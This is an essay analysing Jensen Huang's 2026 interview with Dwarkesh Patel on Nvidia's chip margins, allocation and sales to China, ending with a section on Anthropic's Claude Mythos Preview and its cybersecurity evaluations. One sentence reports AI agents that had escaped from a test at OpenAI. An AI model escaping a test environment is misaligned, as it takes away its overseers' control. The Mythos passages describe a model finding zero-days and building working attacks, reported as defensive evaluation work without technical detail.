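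Huang attributed all of the growth in TPUs and Trainium to Anthropic, which he called "a unique instance, not a trend." Patel mentioned that OpenAI had a deal with AMD and was developing its own chip, Titan. Huang replied that OpenAI still used Nvidia for the vast majority of its computing and that many companies had started and then canceled similar chips. He added that trying the alternatives would remind customers how good Nvidia's chips were.

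He must have meant sales to outside customers, because Google trains Gemini on TPUs and needs more of them as Gemini grows. Even so, a single customer can matter a lot if it is one of the world's biggest buyers of computing. In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, Kantrowitz (2026) counts well-funded companies making "good enough" AI chips as Nvidia's biggest threat, and notes that of the three leading labs, only OpenAI relied on Nvidia. Kantrowitz adds that Anthropic was struggling to meet demand with the chips it had, which suggests that leaving Nvidia had not solved its problems.

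Huang blamed himself for losing Anthropic. In its early years Anthropic needed billions of dollars from a supplier, and Google and Amazon provided the money in return for Anthropic using their chips. Huang had assumed that AI labs could raise money from venture capitalists like any other startup. He now thinks no venture capitalist would have put $5 billion to $10 billion into such a company. He also said Nvidia could not have afforded that investment at the time, which makes his regret a little puzzling. Still, he promised not to repeat the mistake.

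Zvi summarizes the story as Nvidia failing to bribe Anthropic. The story also somewhat weakens Huang's argument about software. If Anthropic went to Google and Amazon because they invested, then CUDA was not enough to keep one of the most demanding customers, and a good team managed to move to other chips. But the move took billions of dollars and years of engineering, which few companies could match.

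Nvidia has since acted on the lesson by investing in Anthropic, and Patel cited reports that it had also put up to $30 billion into OpenAI. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data-center site in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years. Nvidia disclosed that the site will host only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions, and that each new generation of chips there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Google and Amazon used their money to win Anthropic, and Nvidia is now doing the same with OpenAI on a much larger scale.

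Rivals had not visibly hurt Nvidia by November. Its data-center revenue rose from $75.2 billion in the April quarter to $107.6 billion in the October quarter, and its profit margin stayed at about 75%. Huang had told Patel that Nvidia's share of the market was growing. These figures don't show whether he was right, because in a shortage every maker of decent AI chips can sell what it produces, and TPUs and Trainium may have grown faster from a smaller base.

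### What a buyer saves by leaving Nvidia

Patel suggested that a rival chip could compete with Nvidia's as long as it was less than 70% worse, because Nvidia keeps about 70% of the price as gross margin (what is left after the cost of making the product). Huang questioned how much customers would really save, since companies such as Broadcom, which help customers develop their own chips, have margins of about 65%.

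A chip priced for a 65% margin sells for about 14% less than one priced for a 70% margin. If the chip costs $30 to make, the price is $100 at a 70% margin ($30 / 0.30) and about $86 at a 65% margin ($30 / 0.35). On these figures Huang easily wins the exchange, because a buyer who pays $86 needs a chip at least 86% as good as Nvidia's to get as much for the money.

But he had rounded Nvidia's margin down. It was 75% in the quarter when he spoke, and Nvidia reported 74.8% for the October quarter. The rounding changes the result a lot because the calculation depends on the small share of the price that is not margin.

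| Seller's gross margin | Price of a chip that costs $30 to make | Saving compared with Nvidia at 70% | Saving compared with Nvidia at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $120 | – | – |
| 70% | $100 | – | 17% |
| 65% | $86 | 14% | 29% |
| None (buyer pays only the cost of making it) | $30 | 70% | 75% |

With Nvidia's actual margin, a buyer saves about 29%, twice as much as in Huang's version.

The example also assumes that both chips cost the same to make and do the same work, and that the buyer pays nothing else. In practice, the buyer needs its own engineers to design the chip and write software for it. This adds much less to the cost of each chip for a company that buys a million than for one that buys a thousand. Nvidia's margin is an average over everything it sells, and the 65% is Huang's estimate of other companies' business.

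Limited electricity also favors Nvidia. Huang told Stratechery that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which roughly $15 billion to $17 billion pays for land, power and the building. At the midpoints of those ranges, $39 billion is left for chips and other equipment. A 14% saving on all of that would be about $5.6 billion, or 10% of the whole project. A buyer that can only get one gigawatt cannot make up for weaker chips by adding more of them, so the cheaper chips are worth buying only if they do at least 90% as much work per watt as Nvidia's. With the 29% saving, they would need to do about 80% as much. Patel's "70% worse" is therefore much too generous to the rivals, and Huang's question makes the savings sound smaller than they are.

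### How Nvidia decides who gets chips

"We have a shortage of GPUs," Huang said. Patel asked how Nvidia decides which customers get them first. He had heard that it favored newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, to keep a few companies from controlling the market.

Huang denied it. He said Nvidia first works out forecasts with its customers, who then have to place a purchase order. Nvidia fills orders first in, first out, but if a customer's data center isn't ready, it may serve somebody else first so that finished chips don't sit idle. Huang brought up a well-known story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said the dinner was wonderful but nobody begged, and they just had to place an order.

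Patel asked why Nvidia didn't sell to the highest bidder. Huang said it never does that, because customers should be able to rely on the price they were quoted, even if demand "goes through the roof".

Zvi doesn't believe this account, though he says he has no inside information. For years Nvidia charged well below what buyers would have paid, and demand was sometimes many times supply. He thinks first in, first out would have produced a very different distribution of chips from the one people saw. He also finds it hard to reconcile the account with Huang's regrets about Anthropic. He argues that a seller who truly didn't want to pick winners would let prices decide who gets chips.

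Huang's own statements suggest that Nvidia has a good deal of choice over who gets its chips first. He told Patel that CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are, or would not exist at all, without Nvidia's support. Nvidia decides which clouds get its money and agrees forecasts with customers before they order, so it has plenty of influence over who is at the front of the queue. Huang also said that Nvidia makes sure American labs hear about its new products first and get the first chance to buy, which may be good policy but isn't quite first in, first out.

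### Whether exports reduce American supply

Zvi's objection to selling chips to China starts from this shortage. He argues that until Nvidia can meet all demand, every chip it makes for China is one it does not make for America. He thinks this would be a reason against exports even if AI were an ordinary technology with no special dangers.

Huang's queue makes the problem worse if he described it accurately. When the number of chips is fixed and orders are filled strictly first in, first out, a Chinese company's order in March delays an American company's order in April. Serving American buyers first would prevent this. The January 2026 licensing policy came close to requiring that, because sales to China were not supposed to delay American orders. Nvidia could not have met that condition with its ordinary queue and would have had to put Chinese orders behind American ones or fill them from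 stock or capacity that no American customer wanted.

Nvidia could make extra H200s for China without taking 3nm wafers from American customers, because the H200 does not need the 3nm node on which Vera Rubin partly depends. The United States was considering licenses only for the H200 and weaker chips. Patel asked Huang in another context whether Nvidia might use spare capacity on old nodes to make more chips. Huang said that redesigning chips for an old node would cost too much in research, but that he would do it "in a heartbeat" if the world had permanently run out of new capacity. The H200 already exists, so Nvidia would not have to redesign it.

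H200s for China would still need high-bandwidth memory, which was the main thing Nvidia was rushing to buy in the summer of 2026. The H200 uses an older type of memory than Vera Rubin, but the same few companies make both. If memory limits production, making H200s for China could reduce the supply of newer chips for everyone else. Some American buyers who could not get Blackwell chips would also have been glad to get an H200.

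Electricity could change the answer again, because if American companies have nowhere to plug in more chips, sending some to China doesn't deprive them of any they could use. When Huang spoke to Stratechery in March, he most wanted land, power and buildings to become available faster, while the interviewer thought chips were the tighter limit. By August, Huang was telling analysts that supply was holding Nvidia back, so he seems to have agreed with the interviewer by then.

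Nvidia sold so few chips directly to China in 2026 that the effect was small either way. Hopper sales there made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the July quarter and about 2%, or $2.4 billion, in the next quarter. Sales up to the January policy's 50% cap would have had a larger effect, and Huang wanted a looser policy than that.

Kress's assurance that other customers would make up for the sales lost to the November rule is perhaps the best evidence that exports compete with American supply. If those customers can take the chips now, they could presumably have taken at least some of them before. She was reassuring investors and did not say the other customers were American, but her answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips for Chinese users come from a separate supply.

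Over a longer period, exports to China might increase the supply of chips. Huang argues that suppliers build more when they see more demand, and Chinese orders add to demand. He estimates that this expansion takes two or three years. Patel was most worried about China's access to chips in "these next few years", and during that time more chips for China would probably mean somewhat fewer for everyone else.

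## Huang's case for selling chips to China

Huang made his case in pieces, often while answering some other question of Patel's. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. China will have AI chips whatever the United States does. By Huang's count, it makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half of the world's AI researchers, as well as abundant electricity. It already has more than enough computing power for the models that worry Patel.
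2. Developers and open-weight models follow the platform they start on. Half of the world's AI developers are in China, and China contributes more open models than any other country. If Chinese developers work on Nvidia's chips, their models will run best on Nvidia's chips everywhere.
3. The United States should compete in all five layers of the AI industry (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications). It should not give up a market in one layer to protect another.
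4. If Nvidia leaves China, Huawei gets the customers. It can use the world's second-largest computing market to grow, improve its software and then export.
5. Export controls therefore cost the United States more than they protect.

Huang told Patel that Chinese chips are not as good as Nvidia's, but his argument depends only on their being good enough for a country that can connect more of them and has the electricity to run them. He also thinks a shortage of chips pushes good researchers to find better algorithms.

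He had been saying much of this for at least a year. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he said that a computing platform grows because more chips in use attract more developers, whose programs make the chips more useful, so the company sells more of them. Nvidia has benefited from this for a long time, and Huang fears that Huawei will too. If a Chinese lab can't get Nvidia chips, it might tune its next model for Huawei's. A company in India or the Middle East could then download the model for free, find that it works best on Huawei servers, and buy some, which would give developers there a reason to write for Huawei as well. Huang predicted to Patel that in a few years, when America wants to export its technology to such places, it will regret having given up China "for no good reason at all".

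### What a sale to China replaces

Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would win in China because its chips were much better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

This answers the charge of contradiction, since a buyer can prefer Nvidia's chips and still get by with Huawei's. But the more an Nvidia sale replaces Huawei sales, the less compute it adds to China. Suppose Nvidia sells China 100,000 H200s. If the buyers would otherwise have bought the same amount of computing power from Huawei, China gains no extra compute and Huawei loses the whole order. If Huawei had nothing left to sell, China gains the full 100,000 chips' worth of compute and Huawei loses nothing. If Huawei could have supplied 70% of the order, China gains the equivalent of 30,000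 H200s and Huawei loses sales equivalent to the other 70,000.

The more chips China can make for itself, the stronger Huang's case looks. That is why his claim that Huawei had shipped "millions" mattered so much, and why Patel kept asking about factories and memory. If Chinese production is small, selling to China adds a lot of compute and does little immediate harm to Huawei. Selling would still have one benefit, because Chinese developers with more Nvidia chips would have less reason to learn Huawei's software.

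When Patel pressed him on the extra compute, Huang said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He then returned to the benefits. He never estimated the harm from the extra compute, so the conclusion that the drawbacks of export controls outweigh their protection depends on his view that this harm is close to zero.

Huang told Patel that American policy had "accelerated" the Chinese chip industry, but whether that is true also depends on which controls he means. *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (The Long Game Podcast, 2026) quotes the economic historian Chris Miller, who thinks that without export controls China would be the world's second-largest manufacturer of leading-edge chips. If Miller is right, controls as a whole have held the industry back. Both men could be partly right. A ban on selling chips sends customers to Huawei, but a ban on selling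 chipmaking machines limits what Huawei can deliver.

Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Huang that Washington had its export policy "precisely backwards" because it restricted chips but let China buy so much of the equipment for making them. Selling chips and withholding the equipment may fit Huang's argument best, because Huawei would then have fewer customers and fewer factories. The drawback is that the better the equipment ban works, the more each Nvidia chip adds to China's total.

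### The five layers

Huang explained the layers to the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026, according to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of their conversation. By infrastructure he means cloud services and the data centers he calls AI factories. The model layer includes models of chemistry, biology and driving as well as language. He cares most about the top layer, applications in law, medicine, manufacturing and every other industry. He had told Patel that whoever uses AI most will benefit most from it.

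Huang uses the layers to argue that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. America is short of electricity, so it needs chips that do as much work as possible per watt, while China has enough spare power to run older, less efficient chips. He also complains that controls are unfair to the chip layer.

The fairness complaint is weaker than it sounds, because helping one layer can hurt another. Better chips would help Chinese labs compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. A policy that wins the chip layer in China could therefore reduce America's lead in models, so America may not be able to "win all five", as Huang wants. He might accept that, since good free models from any country are useful to companies that build applications. But then he is also asking companies in one layer to give something up for those in another.

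### What he would keep back

Huang told Patel, "We should always be first and we should always have more," and said Vera Rubin was for the United States. "Nobody's advocating all or nothing," he said, explaining that "all" would mean shipping everything to China at all times, though critics sometimes describe him as wanting to sell China everything. He did not promise that Nvidia would succeed there ("If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?"), but he asked for "more balanced" regulation that would let it compete.

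Huang also agreed that it would be bad if a Chinese lab built the next Mythos first. When Patel asked how American chips would prevent an attack, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

What he left out was a number. He did not say how many chips China should get, or how far behind the newest ones they should be. "First" and "more" rule out very little by themselves. Huang claimed that America has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, and a country with that kind of lead could sell China an enormous number of chips and still have more. (The figure is also hard to reconcile with his first premise. Patel had cited estimates that China had a tenth of America's compute, which Huang treated as too pessimistic about China, and his own figure would give it a hundredth.)

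### The telecommunications precedent

Huang's main historical example was telecommunications. He told Patel that policies like the ones Patel was defending had driven the American industry out of "basically the world", so that the country no longer controlled its own networks. He used the example again in a statement to two House committees on December 1, 2026, saying, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G" (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

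America did lose most of its network-equipment industry. Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment division, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Finland's Nokia took over the combined company in 2016. Motorola sold most of its mobile-network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia now lead the world market for mobile-network equipment. American companies remain strong in related products, such as Cisco's routers and Qualcomm's phone chips.

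Export controls explain little of this. Cold War rules restricted sales of advanced telecommunications equipment to China until the early 1990s, which is probably the closest match to Huang's account. But Lucent and Motorola later did a lot of business in China, where Motorola was one of the biggest foreign companies. They had the access that Huang wants for Nvidia, and Huawei still overtook them. The US government put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, years after both companies' network businesses had come under foreign ownership.

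Other policies probably mattered more. European governments backed a single digital standard for mobile phones, GSM, which spread around the world and gave Ericsson and Nokia a huge market for one design. American regulators let operators choose between several standards. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 also encouraged many new phone companies, and Lucent lent some of them the money to buy its equipment. When the boom ended in 2000 and 2001, many of these customers failed, and Lucent nearly did too. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's data center look like a closer parallel to what happened to Lucent than its exclusion from China does.

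Huawei's history supports Huang's fourth premise. The company grew in a large home market that favored Chinese suppliers, then sold abroad with help from Chinese state bank loans. It could do the same with AI chips. But Beijing was responsible for much of that favoritism, and China doesn't have to buy American chips just because the US decides to sell them, as Nvidia found with the H200. EconoTimes notes that Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on that chip in the first half of its fiscal year.

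Nvidia's customers also can't leave as easily as Lucent's could. Phone networks follow shared standards, so an operator can change suppliers when it builds the next generation, whereas CUDA belongs to Nvidia. Huang insisted on this difference when Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without stopping Chinese rivals, replying, "We are not a car." If he is right, Nvidia is safer than Lucent was, but any customers it loses to Huawei will be harder to win back.

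Losing the telecommunications industry has also hurt America less than he implied. American operators now buy mostly from Swedish, Finnish and South Korean companies rather than from Chinese ones.

### From April to December

After the interview, Huang still thought Nvidia should be able to sell in China, but he gave different reasons. In May he said that China had "all the chips they need. That's the reason why they don't need ours," according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026). He added that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting. This makes controls look useless, but it also makes Nvidia less likely to win Chinese developers back, though he had told Patel a month earlier that it was "not too late".

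In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap model close to the best American ones, and some of Trump's officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. Huang opposed this in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. He called the models "excellent", said American companies should "absolutely" be able to use them, and argued that free AI is good for chips because more people will run it. In the same interview, he said governments should regulate particular uses of AI, such as those in medicine or driving, and leave the underlying technology alone. 林 (2026) published a longer version of the interview in Chinese, *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存*.

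Huang's praise for Chinese models fits what he told Patel, because he had objected only to models that run best on Huawei's chips. His confidence is harder to explain, because in April he had warned that the Chinese tech stack would become "superior to ours" as open models spread. In July he told Axios that there was "zero possibility" of China running American companies off the road, and he rejected the idea of an AI race "with an endpoint".

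Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that much of Klein's interview, which came out on September 23, was about AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI. 冷眸 reports that Huang argued America should worry less about who has the best model and more about how widely its industries use AI. He said that 80% of American startups use Chinese open models, and that banning chip exports could hurt American companies. By then he was talking less about beating China and more about adoption, which would also sell more chips.

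By December, Huang was again emphasizing competition. The policy section of *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate (Huang, 2026), began with "America must win the global AI competition" and gave three principles: the world's AI should run on American technology, America should get the best chips first and have the most of them, and open models are important to American innovation. He left out Huawei and 5G, which he had brought up in the House two days before. He also admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". The testimony changed his tone more than his policy, since all three principles were already in the April interview.

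### Nvidia's commercial interest

Nvidia would make a lot of money from the policy Huang recommends. In 2025 he told Stratechery that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. The ban on the H20 alone had made Nvidia write off $5.5 billion and give up $15 billion in sales. Huang has also lobbied for the policy in person. Fortune (2025) reported that he met separately with Trump and a group of Republican senators on December 3, 2025, when the industry's aims included limited chip sales to China. Trump approved H200 sales to China five days later. In June 2026, Warren (2026) complained that Huang had time for a private dinner with Republican senators but had declined to testify in public, and asked whether he was lobbying against bills on chip exports.

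While chips are scarce, Nvidia's main interest in selling to China may be to keep Huawei from becoming a worldwide competitor. That could be worth far more than the immediate revenue.

None of this makes Huang's argument wrong. Its premises are about Chinese factories, developers and customers, and other people can check them. He also competes with Huawei for orders, so he may notice its progress before officials in Washington do. Nvidia's interests also partly overlap with America's, because Nvidia pays American taxes and its success keeps developers on American technology.

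Nvidia gets the money from a sale, while everyone else shares the danger if the buyer uses the chips for cyberattacks or weapons. Huang therefore has a much stronger incentive to assess the benefits of a sale accurately than the harms. For years he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he expressed none of that certainty in his House interview. If China already has all the compute it needs, as Huang claims, selling it chips would do little harm, but that claim needs better support than his word.

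## Patel's case for withholding chips

Patel's case also came out in pieces, and Huang interrupted several of them. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. AI labs need compute both to train models and to run them.
2. Strong models can do serious harm, for example by finding flaws in other people's software, as Mythos does.
3. The side with more compute will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and it can then run more copies of the model.
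4. A lead of a few years, or even a few months, gives defenders time to prepare.
5. China is short of compute, and Nvidia's chips would add to what it has.
6. So every chip Nvidia sells there has a security cost, even if China already has many.

Huang fought hardest over the fifth premise. Patel's evidence for it was statements by Chinese executives, two of whom are quoted in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in 2025 that the shortage of computing resources was the most severe problem. Both men want to buy chips, so they have some reason to exaggerate, but they were also admitting a weakness in public. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration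 or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp in China's debate that thinks Chinese AI will fall behind without the best chips available.

### Why the argument needs no threshold

Huang said that Patel's argument worked only at the extremes. He said that American labs could stay safely ahead only if China had no compute at all, and that China had already passed any threshold Patel could be worried about. He later called such extremes "childish". Patel replied that he had no threshold in mind, and that "any marginal compute is helpful."

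Simple arithmetic supports Patel. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to about a quarter each year, or by half every six months. If a lab has to wait for the cost to fall before it can train a certain model, doubling its compute would let it train the model six months sooner, and adding 10% would save about 25 days. Extra chips keep helping as long as there is a better model that the lab can't yet train.

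The same arithmetic also partly supports Huang. An extra 100,000 chips would bring the next model forward by six months for a country that has 100,000, but by only 25 days for a country that has a million. If China already has a lot of compute, each additional chip speeds up its training by less, though always by some amount.

Running models is different, because 10% more chips can run about 10% more copies, however many are already running. Some copies would find flaws that others had already found, so the harm might grow more slowly than the number of copies, but there is no clear reason it would stop growing. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* makes the same point about armies, which can keep finding uses for more compute just as companies can.

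Huang's threshold does matter for any single model. If China can already train a model like Mythos, withholding chips won't prevent that. Withholding them could still delay the next model and limit the number of copies of the current one.

Huang also replied that clever algorithms make up for missing chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs had turned to efficiency because they lacked the compute of their American competitors. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also gives Huang some support. It examines how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under a cap on compute, and concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's fullest statement of the case for controls, disagrees, arguing that labs with more compute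 can run more experiments and so find more improvements.

Even if Huang is right about this, better algorithms don't close the gap when both countries can use them. A technique that doubles efficiency is worth an extra 100,000 chips to a country that has 100,000, and an extra million to a country that has a million. To close the gap, Chinese researchers would have to find better techniques than the Americans and keep them secret, which is difficult for labs that publish their models.

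The harm from selling chips to China depends mostly on how many Nvidia sells. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The institute expected Chinese companies to buy enormous quantities, but Beijing did not let them, so the actual effect in 2026 was far smaller.

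Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, argued that the number of chips sold matters far more than their type. In his view, many of the first couple of hundred thousand H200s would only replace chips that Chinese labs would otherwise have smuggled in or used remotely. Sales of that size would leave America with a large advantage, but sales of several million might not.

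The existing controls mostly limit how powerful each chip may be. If Patel is right that total compute is what counts, it makes more sense to limit the number of chips than their speed. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* makes a similar complaint, that the controls don't protect America's relative advantage in compute. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) suggests that governments focus on compute partly because it suits the way they already enforce export rules, by setting thresholds, licensing shipments and inspecting hardware.

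### Asking each other to admit the obvious

When Patel said that any marginal compute helps China, Huang wanted him to acknowledge that any marginal sale benefits the American technology industry. Patel wouldn't, because the chips might train or run models that can attack American software. Huang said that by this logic one could object to selling microprocessors, memory chips or even electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory.

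A few minutes later Patel tried to make his case in steps. He said that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, and that better chips mean more compute. Huang answered that they were better because they were easier to program, then granted that "of course" Nvidia would be sending China compute and asked, "So what?" He conceded the fact on which Patel's argument rests, but not that the extra compute is a drawback.

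Patel suggested leaving the benefits aside for a moment and said it would have been very bad if China had built a model like Mythos earlier and deployed it widely. He asked Huang directly whether he acknowledged that as a potential cost of selling chips. Huang came closest to saying yes with the word "also" when he began his reply, "I'll also tell you the potential cost." He then described the cost of not selling them.

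Huang was right that a marginal cost doesn't settle the question, because there is also a marginal benefit. A sale brings in revenue, gives some developers a reason to stay with CUDA and may take a customer from Huawei. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the American ban was giving Beijing exactly what it wanted. Patel could have admitted that sales have some benefit without giving up anything important. He more or less did so just before his direct question, when he said they were trying to work out whether the benefit was worth the cost. Zvi, otherwise very hard on Huang, agrees that a sale is good by default if you know nothing else about it, but thinks we know a lot about these sales.

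Neither man quantified the harm or benefit he described. If China had a million comparable chips, selling it another 20,000 would bring its next model forward by about five days, by the arithmetic above. A government could reasonably accept that in return for something valuable. But 20,000 chips would probably not keep many developers on Nvidia's platform. Huang wants to keep half of the world's AI developers, and a sale large enough to do that would also give China much more compute.

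### What a supplier owes

Huang's remark about electricity raises the older question of what responsibility a supplier has for uses of its product that it can foresee but not control.

Nvidia can foresee some military use of its chips. Huang has said elsewhere that China doesn't need them to build its military, but according to ChinaTalk, researchers at Georgetown University have found the Chinese army's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware. Feith, a former national security official in the Trump administration, told the Senate Banking Committee about Super Micro, a server maker that is one of Nvidia's largest customers (Feith 2026). Prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers to China, and Reuters reported that two universities close to the Chinese army had bought from the company.

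A supplier's responsibility for harm seems to depend more on how much difference its supply makes than on whether it foresaw the harm. Any power company knows that some of its customers are criminals, but that alone doesn't make it responsible for their crimes. China has plenty of electricity, so one more power station would add little to its ability to attack. One more shipment of AI chips would add more if China is short of them. Nvidia would have a better defense if Huawei could fill every order that Nvidia turned down.

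Zvi would mostly leave the decision to the government, and he doesn't much begrudge a businessman who sells to anyone he is permitted to sell to. He objects that Huang keeps misleading people to get that permission. By contrast, Chhabra (2025), testifying to senators for Anthropic, said that AI companies themselves have a responsibility to put national security first. He gave the example of Anthropic refusing to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. That decision presumably cost Anthropic some revenue, but it kept its models away from competitors.

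The government seems the better judge of whether China should have the chips at all. It has intelligence that Nvidia lacks, and if Nvidia alone refused to sell, the orders could go to AMD. But Nvidia knows more about its own customers, and a license doesn't guarantee that the chips stay where they should. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions on H200 sales are hard to audit and enforce afterwards. Since officials rely partly on what Nvidia tells them, the company should at least describe the risks accurately, and Huang's "So what?" doesn't do that.

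Two of the bills Feith urged the Senate to pass would divide the duty roughly this way. The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to add technical measures that detect diversion. The AI Overwatch Act would put export limits into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and certify the sale before approving a sensitive license.

### The advocates' own versions

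Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that American policy since 2022 had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China. Advocates of export controls give more reasons for this policy than Patel did.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) sets out the theory behind the head start. As AI gets more efficient, more people can afford any given capability, while those with the most compute use the same gains to reach new ones. The biggest investors are therefore likely to discover dangerous capabilities first and have some time to respond before others catch up. The paper also warns that some capabilities may have no adequate defense, in which case a lead only postpones the harm.

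Unlike Patel's argument, Amodei's January 2025 essay relied on a threshold. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Controls could therefore work even if China got tens of thousands of chips, as long as it didn't get millions. This makes smuggling look less serious, but the case then depends on his estimate of how many chips such a system needs.

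Anthropic published its version of the argument a month after the interview. The company says America could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI capabilities by 2028 if Washington stops chip smuggling, restricts overseas data centers and prevents Chinese labs from copying American models through their outputs. Patel talked mainly about cyberattacks, while Anthropic is at least as worried that the Chinese government would use AI to automate surveillance and repression.

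Anthropic also argues that a close race would push labs in both countries to release models without enough testing. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he mainly feared a race between two evenly matched countries. The argument is only partly convincing, because American labs also race each other, and a lead over China doesn't give any one of them time to wait.

Feith answers Huang's claim that controls push China to build its own industry by noting that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail even though America had no comparable controls on them. This is a good reply, but it also suggests that China often succeeds when it tries, so America's lead in chips may not last. Feith adds that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of success, because Chinese cloud companies could use Nvidia's chips to compete with American rivals abroad.

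In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei rejects Huang's framing. He thinks people who want to spread the American technology stack treat AI as a trade issue, when it will soon be the main source of military and economic power. A country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that meet their standards.

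These advocates find it hardest to accept the loss of the good that the missing chips would have done. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and everyday life. But controls can't separate the two, because hospitals and hackers use the same chips. As AI becomes more powerful, the controls provide more protection but also withhold greater benefits, so an advocate who expects AI to transform medicine has to count a large loss in China.

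Amodei had told Patel in February that America could sell China the cures. Selling the finished product works for a new drug, but not for a clinic, school or factory that needs to run a model all day. Those would need chips in China or access to someone else's models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude there. Chinese companies can still run their own models on the chips they have, so the loss is partial. But advocates of a longer lead are asking more than a billion people to wait longer.

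## Mythos and the value of a head start

Patel had Mythos in mind when he argued that a lead gives defenders time to prepare. As he described it to Huang, Anthropic holds the model back for a month while American companies "patch up all their vulnerabilities", then releases it. Enough has happened since April to check how this went.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026, eight days before the interview came out. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

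They had spent several weeks using the model to look for zero-days, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. It found some in every major operating system and every major web browser. They counted thousands across these and other software that seemed to be of high or critical severity. The examples they describe are mostly mistakes in how a program handles memory, partly because such flaws are easy to confirm.

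The oldest flaw Mythos found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Many firewalls run on this operating system, which has a reputation for security. An attacker could have crashed any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The search took a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which most big video services use. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the FFmpeg flaw was not very dangerous. The developers have fixed both flaws.

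Mythos improved even more at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave it a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced a working attack from them twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and had one the next morning.

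Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. It set up Project Glasswing to give defenders access first, starting with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

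Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage for a while if labs release them carelessly. Huang was more relaxed, telling Patel that finding bugs is what AI is supposed to do and that he was delighted it had become so good at this.

### Outside tests and skeptics

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73% of AISI's short expert-level tasks, none of which any model could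 solve before April 2025.

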